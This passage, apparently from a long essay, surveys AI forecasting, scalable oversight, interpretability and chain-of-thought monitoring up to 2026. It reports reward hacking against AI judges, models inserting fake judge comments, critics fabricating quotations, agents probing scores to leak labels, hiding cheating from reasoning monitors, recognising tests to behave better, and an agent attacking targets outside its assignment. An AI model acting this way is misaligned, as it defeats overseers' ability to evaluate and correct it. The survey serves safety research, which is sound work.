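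*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would produce scores quickly, but people who forecast such milestones well may not forecast distant ones well. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

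### Benchmarks, revenue and public concern

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey of 421 people around the start of 2025. The survey's technical and social forecasts can be compared directly. Most participants were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
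|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human reference = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

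The benchmark forecasts were clearly better than the revenue forecast. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting revenue of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying their implied growth of 3.4 times to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, so the old data explains roughly 40% of the miss, and underestimated growth explains the rest. The forecasters also expected the public to worry about technology roughly three times as much as it did.

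Forecasts about the whole economy have done well so far, but mostly because little has changed. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. A forecast of no change would have done as well. Predictions of large economic effects can be decades too early, as Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating growth was.

### Expectations at the end of 2026

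Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, now range from next year to the middle of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, surveyed in April and May. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group considered 80% likely. The survey counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

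The experts gave AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, so its arrival in the 2020s would be strong evidence against their forecast. Their shorter-range forecasts already look too slow. They expected the best time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His forecast will be wrong if no such system exists by late 2029. He has also proposed testing whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of originality, but failure would be harder to interpret because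 far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from.

In November, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The 65% forecast will have a squared error of 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't. A miss alone would not refute him, since he allows a 35% chance of one. It would be stronger evidence against him if leading models at the end of 2027 still failed at many kinds of mental work that most people find easy, because he would then have misjudged how much progress was still needed as well as the date.

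In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The absence of large effects on GDP and jobs fits their view, but it would also fit a short delay before a sudden change. Fast growth in AI revenue counts slightly against them, though a company can buy AI without reorganising its work around it. The evidence against them would be stronger if many ordinary firms handed whole jobs to AI within months of a model becoming able to do them, or if models caught up on open-ended work.

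Both Legg and Kapoor's group could be right, since an AI system could match people's abilities in 2027 and still take decades to change most workplaces. The slow adoption that Kapoor's group describes offers the least protection inside the AI companies, where staff can use a model that nobody outside has seen to help develop the next one.

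## Supervising systems more capable than the supervisor, 2018 to 2026

Staff who use one AI model to build the next have to judge the first model's work, and training relies on the same kind of judgment. Where no automatic test exists, a person or another model grades each answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high grade. Developers also need graders to test the finished model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. A grader who can't tell good code from bad will reward some bad code during training and miss it in testing.

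Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows on a small scale how supervision can fail. Wang trained small language models on school mathematics, with other models as judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. One problem was to find how many pictures three people drew in total. The model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, which was nearly five times the model's size, still accepted the answer.

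During training, a smaller judge went from accepting 69% of the same model's answers to new problems to accepting 90%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 60%. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, because training makes any wrong answer that the judge accepts more common. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about five points.

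### Whether judging is easier than producing

Scalable oversight tries to let a weaker supervisor judge a stronger system's work. Most of its methods assume that judging is easier than producing, just as a sudoku can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found such a gap in every model tested on programming and logic puzzles. Models that solved 60 to 74% of the problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76 to 91% of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because if 70% of the answers are right, a judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time.

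Unlike a sudoku, most important work doesn't come with rules. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that checking is easy only after somebody has specified what counts as correct. Writing that specification is itself a kind of production, and later checks won't cover anything it leaves out.

Checking an answer may be no easier than producing one when the answer is a plain fact. Someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed gains little from seeing a proposed date, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no advantage for checking on one set of factual questions. Checking also depends on how hard the problem is for the judge. In tests on hard science problems, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that AI judges miss illegitimate shortcuts on problems they can't solve themselves. Similarly, a chess novice may well judge moves better than he makes them, but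 that doesn't help him check a grandmaster's move unless he can judge moves better than the grandmaster makes them.

The assumption is weakest when a model trains against its judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only formal checkers, such as those for mathematical proofs, stay reliable under such training. Even without such training, an imperfect judge wastes much of a model's ability. In the paper's simulation, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved half the improvement that a perfect judge would have.

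### Splitting a task into parts

In 2018 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the method as combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard one. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a bridge design is safe. She asks a model which loads the bridge must carry, which beams carry them, and whether each beam is strong enough. She can check each answer, and together the answers tell her whether the design is safe. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps answer the subquestions of a harder question.

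Small errors add up in this method. If the engineer judges each of 50 parts correctly 98% of the time, and her errors are independent, she gets all 50 right only 36% of the time. Some faults also don't belong to any single part, as when two beams are each strong enough but rest on the same weak column.

*FormalJudge* (2026) uses an AI judge only to extract small facts from the record of what another AI system did, such as whether it ran a test and what it reported afterwards. A logic solver then works out whether the facts are consistent, which removes the errors the judge could make in combining them. In an experiment on detecting deception by a model with 72 billion parameters, a judge with 7 billion did far better with this method than with ordinary judging. The method still depends on the extracted facts being correct and on the record containing the relevant facts.

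### Critiques and debates

An alternative to splitting the work is to have a second model look for a fault and show the judge where it is. In the picture problem, the critic would only have to write that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41. The judge then has less to take in, which helps because, by Ashby's law, how much anyone can take in limits what they can regulate. Elasky and colleagues recount that AI-written critiques had already helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported flaws that weren't there. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

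In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the critic has its own answer to defend. Two equally capable models might argue over whether a 900-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One quotes a clause on page 612 that allows it, and the other quotes an amendment on page 880 that cancels the clause. The judge needs to read only those two pages. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes debate as using another superhuman system to point out flaws in the first one's output. Debate works only if it is harder for a model to defend a lie than for its opponent to expose it.

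Early debate experiments used questions about a story that the judge could not see. The usual comparison was "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. For a 2023 study, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, according to one of the researchers in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models do the debating. AI judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

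Debaters in these tests could quote passages that the judge had never read, so part of the benefit came from finding evidence. The benefit shrank when judges could see the text. Elasky and colleagues therefore showed the judge everything. In their study, a stronger model solved a problem and argued for its answer, with or without a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

The critic helped in three of five model pairings. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. Almost all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

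In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also became less careful. In the correct verdicts the team reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself at least 67% of the time without a critic, but at most 31% of the time with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions before relying on a critic.

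### Debate during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind under the pressure that had fooled Wang's judges. They trained a Gemini model on hard competition mathematics. A smaller Gemini model, without access to the correct answers, judged each solution eight separate times. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received the remainder, 0.25 in this example.

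| What determined the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems by itself, so the model it trained was better than the judge.

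The two-point gain is modest, and the stability of the result matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it peaked and then fell as the solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by the time training was 30% complete. Without a critic, a developer who had no correct answers to compare against would not know when to stop training.

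But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. The team limited critiques to 150 words, which solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solver. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training leads to this kind of manipulation by default.

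They also rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The model could learn to recognise correct solutions, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge of them. A debater that knows the truth and is trying to convince the judge of it may therefore still lose. Mathematics should be a favourable case because the judge can check individual steps. The team does not know whether the benefit extends to questions without definite answers.

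### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had 507 people judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with the debate but did not improve with a single adviser.

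Debate clearly helped these judges, but their 57.6% accuracy was not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Pooling several people's votes, weighted by how confident they were, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most oversight experiments use AI judges as cheap substitutes for people, so this difference makes their results harder to interpret.

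Carro and colleagues also found signs that wrong answers can be more persuasive than right ones. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time during discussion, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. The team had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, so the judges who were wrong may have switched less often because they were following those instructions.

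Another problem is that people who see an AI's answer before researching a question may do no better than if they had simply accepted it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answers, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. The half who also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given 75%.

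The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was correct.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference to the model explains part of an influential 2022 result in which people working with a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 70%, while a model scores 75%. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 85%, even though she catches none of the model's errors on the questions she can't answer. If she knows none of the answers, the pair does no better than the model alone.

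### Weak labels for a strong student

Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, some of which will be wrong, and relies on the model not to copy the mistakes. For example, if a trainee doctor labels a thousand X-rays and gets a fifth of them wrong at random, a strong model trained on the labels will tend to learn what a fracture looks like, because no simple rule reproduces random errors. But if the trainee always misses one type of fracture, the model can learn to miss it too.

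Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered, (S − W)/(C − W). W is the weak supervisor's score, S is the student's score after training on the weak labels, and C is what the student would score after training on correct labels. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 90%, the share is 0.5.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Encouraging GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident raised this to nearly 80%. The basic method recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. That was a bad sign, because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

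In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to chatbot preferences with much smaller models. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. That score had to be calculated from correct labels, so a supervisor of superhuman AI would not have it. Some agents exploited the score by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether it rose, which revealed the correct label. In the programming tests, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need a weak supervisor.

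The best method also worked on new mathematics and programming data, but another leading method brought no clear improvement when the team tried it in Anthropic's production system. The researchers caught the tricks in this experiment because they had the correct labels. Anthropic has since cited an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where flawed human judgment lets their errors pass.

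### Success as the capability gap widens

The experiments so far test one supervisor and one system at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight fails as the system pulls ahead. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles. The ratings work as in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

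p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

The team then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating, which came from public votes on chatbots' answers. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The trend was worse for code with a hidden fault, where skill at planting faults rose faster than skill at finding them. This was mostly because stronger models planted more faults that worked, though these were no harder to spot than the working faults planted by weaker models.

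A weak overseer might do better by working in steps. It checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the target. The whole chain fails if any step does. When both ratings rise point for point with general ability, n equal steps succeed with probability

p(n) = (1 + 10^((S/n − a)/400))^(−n)

where S is the gap in general rating and a is the overseer's advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability.

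One of the paper's illustrations has a gap of S = 500 points and an advantage of a = 200 points. A single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each covers only 250 points and succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 16%. In the table, the advantage stays at 200 points and the gap varies.

| Gap in general rating | Success in one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
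|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 24% | 2 | 25% |
| 500 | 15% | 2 | 18% |
| 800 | 3% | 3 | 7% |

Extra steps help, but they don't stop the decline. Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their own games to estimate success at a gap of 400 points with the best number of steps. At that gap, the overseer would find the killer in the party game Mafia 13.5% of the time, catch the hidden fault in code 10.0% of the time, and stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario 9.4% of the time. The estimate for debate was highest, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would succeed half the time.

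These numbers are rough extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400. The opponents also evaded oversight because their prompts told them to, and a model that had learned to do so in training might be better at it.

Wang's results leave open whether oversight depends more on the gap between judge and model or on the judge's own accuracy. In one comparison, a judge about six times the size of the model it graded began to fail 2.6 times sooner than a more accurate judge about five times the size of its model. If accuracy matters most, developers could keep oversight working by improving the judge, even as the systems it grades gain a larger lead over it. But with 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang could not separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all of the judges were also at least as large as the models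 they graded, whereas the main concern is about judges less capable than the models they grade.

### AI supervisors in a chain

Errors accumulate if each generation of AI has to approve the next. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case where any failure is permanent. If each generation has a 10% chance of escaping oversight, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after 6.6 generations. That takes more than six years if a new generation arrives every year, but just over two if one arrives every four months, even if oversight of each generation is equally reliable.

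The formula treats failures as independent, which may be too optimistic. If one generation passes a flaw on to the next, the next could be worse at catching it. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training data. That similarity is realistic if developers use each model to train its successor, but it makes the results less informative about people supervising a system very different from themselves.

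Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined the verdicts of several AI judges and found no dataset on which the panel clearly beat its most accurate member. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but it did not help panels made up of copies of one model.

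*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. It also found no research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

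## Reading a model's workings and its reasoning, 2020 to 2026

A supervisor who can't judge an answer may still learn something from how the model produced it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside the network, and overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Both are ways to test George Dyson's third law, that intelligent systems are too complicated to understand.

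### Why single neurons rarely have one meaning

The simplest approach is to find out what activates each neuron. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a network that labels photographs. Some neurons had a clear function, such as one that detected cars by combining the outputs of neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. Another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so an engineer can't tell from its activity alone which of these is in the picture.

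Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic explained this in 2022 with an idea called superposition. A network has to represent far more things, called features, than it has neurons, so it represents each feature by a pattern of activity across many neurons. In one of their small examples, two neurons represent five features. On a chart with one axis for each neuron, the features are five arrows from the centre, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the current activity points along that feature's arrow. If only feature 1 is active, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and ignoring anything that isn't positive leaves only feature 1.

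The method fails when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each reads only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62 even though it is inactive. Superposition works because most features are rare and so are seldom active together.

### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the mixed features. It converts the activity x at one point in the model into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from that list. Training minimises

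|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of features. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding. The second makes it cheaper to describe a text about a bridge with one bridge feature than with several features that each stand for a mixture of things.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the team held this feature at a high value, the model claimed to be the bridge, which showed that the feature influences what the model writes.

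The list of features was far from complete. The model could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. That year, OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activity that an autoencoder had rebuilt from 16 million features. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the autoencoder had missed a substantial part of what makes GPT-4 capable.

### Tracing one answer

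A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The team built the graphs by replacing parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable substitute made of about 30 million features, then removing weak connections from the graphs.

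In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together raise the probability of "Austin". A direct link also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with simple association.

To check the graph, the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the team switched on Byzantine Empire features instead, it answered "Constantinople". These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step.

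Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captures only part of the mechanism behind a single token. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took a person a few hours. If each token took three hours, understanding a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

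### Narrower aims

Google DeepMind's interpretability team became disappointed with sparse autoencoders in 2025. In the team's tests, a probe detected harmful requests better than features from an autoencoder did. A probe is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, with weights fitted to labelled examples. It can flag a harmful request without explaining how the model processes it. By December the team, led by Neel Nanda, had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to narrower problems on which it could measure progress. In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported that it was using probes to detect misuse of Gemini, after finding that earlier designs trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

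In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself easier to read by training small networks in which most connection weights were zero. The parts responsible for simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks with the same pretraining loss. However, such networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal capability, so they are not a practical replacement for the leading models.

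Narrower methods have already changed the result of a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, at first showed no misbehaviour in some of Anthropic's existing tests. But Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and when they suppressed it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Altering a model's internals can itself cause misbehaviour, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in ordinary use, but the experiment does show that the original result of zero was unreliable.

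In 2026 Anthropic applied this kind of analysis much more widely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored the evidence in each. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32 to 36% for three earlier models, this evidence linked an internal sign of recognising a test to a choice the model made. With a Mythos model, the tools also found cases that left no trace in the written reasoning. This is probably the most useful kind of interpretability result of 2026, because reading the model's text would have missed them.

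### Whether understanding is keeping up

Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a model they understand, so they can't draw a trend line like the one for capability. At a doubling time of four months, the length of software task that leading models can complete grew about 32-fold between March 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues published their graphs, and November 2026. I see no sign that full explanations improved nearly as fast. Researchers have made better progress on tools that detect one chosen thing, such as whether a model recognizes that it is being tested.

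In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Automation could remove the hours of human work involved, but people would then have to trust the AI systems that read the models. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has warned policymakers that monitoring is advancing too slowly compared with the models.

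These results support Dyson's third law as a description of the present, since nobody understands a leading model as a whole. But the Dallas example shows that people can work out parts of a model's reasoning and test their explanation, so the results don't support the law as a permanent limit.

### The reasoning that models write down

Written reasoning is much easier to read than internal activity. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from many AI companies and institutes, explains why it can also be informative. A model's internal activity passes through a fixed number of layers for each token. A calculation that needs more steps than the layers allow has to continue through the text, where an overseer can see it. On easier tasks, the model can do the work internally and may write its reasoning down only because it tends to.

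Reading a model's written reasoning can help overseers catch cheating. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of certain cheats on programming tasks, compared with 60% for one given only the model's actions.

But a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drove its answer. In another 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

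A model's explanation of its own method can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

Using a hint takes little reasoning, so these failures don't rule out monitoring on harder work. In August 2025 METR reproduced a Google DeepMind result on other companies' models, which also struggled to evade monitors. METR's October study found that monitors detected models working on a secret second task more easily when that task was harder, as Korbak and colleagues' argument would predict.

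### Training that makes reasoning less readable

Korbak and colleagues list several training choices that could make written reasoning less useful:

- **Rewarding only results.** Reinforcement learning then gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, and the text may drift away from ordinary language.
- **Grading the reasoning.** When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.
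- **Rewarding polished answers.** Training a model to make its final answers look good may carry over to its reasoning.
- **Replacing words with internal numbers.** Some designs let a model reason over many steps without producing text. According to Forkast, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has warned that scaling up such designs could destroy overseers' ability to monitor reasoning.

By September 2026, written reasoning had become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. The gap between the two models narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it remained on some tasks.

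OpenAI also tested how well models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. These instructions were harmless, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor. Training can increase this control. In April, METR trained four models on small sets of examples, which raised their average success on other tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%.

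None of the choices that Korbak and colleagues list clearly accounts for the change in Astra. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade the reasoning directly, and quite confident that the model's design was not the cause. Astra's control and its ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning both increased during reinforcement learning. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks models can complete without written reasoning may have become about ten times longer. If so, fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning.

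OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. But when OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the company found weaknesses in its monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could use this ability to underperform on a test of dangerous skills or to seem safer than it is. The ability also seems to grow without anyone deliberately teaching it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during reinforcement learning meant to improve capability.

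On 16 November 2026 METR published a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as intended. The researchers found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests. Models often noticed that the setting looked fake or that the task was a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave. A model with this ability could behave especially well on alignment tests and still show its full skill on capability tests. If it did, its good alignment results would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

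OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared the next day. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed about the same on most alignment tests. He argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found references to being tested in the model's reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short study were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

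A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent tests, but would behave well in any test it recognises. Only the tests it didn't recognise are then evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The last column gives the highest rate of misbehaviour that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time.

| Tests recognised | Informative tests | Misbehaviour rate not ruled out |
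|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

A clean record is still useful evidence if a model recognises half the tests, but it is almost worthless if the model recognises nearly all of them. Evaluators also don't know which row applies, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring made its results substantially better if the description was correct and substantially worse if it was wrong.

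This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). In one honeypot, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The added sentence also gave the model a hint about what the test was for. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the findings very tentative.

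Bad results can be hard to interpret too. In simulated security exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. With a clearer ban, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, the exercises would be weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But models from other companies had previously mistaken parts of real settings for simulations and then gone beyond their assignments.

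More realistic tests help with part of the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with simulated tools, and flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, so part of the improvement could come from Astra writing less of its reasoning down.

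## Checking results that people do not understand, 2026

People who can check a finished piece of work don't need to understand the system that produced it or trust how that system behaved in tests. The clearest cases come from mathematics, where AI systems in 2026 produced results that computers verified within hours or days but that mathematicians are still trying to explain.

### A counterexample anyone can check

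The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, nearby points always go to different places. According to the conjecture, distant points must then go to different places too. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that breaks this rule. In one form, it sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

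u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

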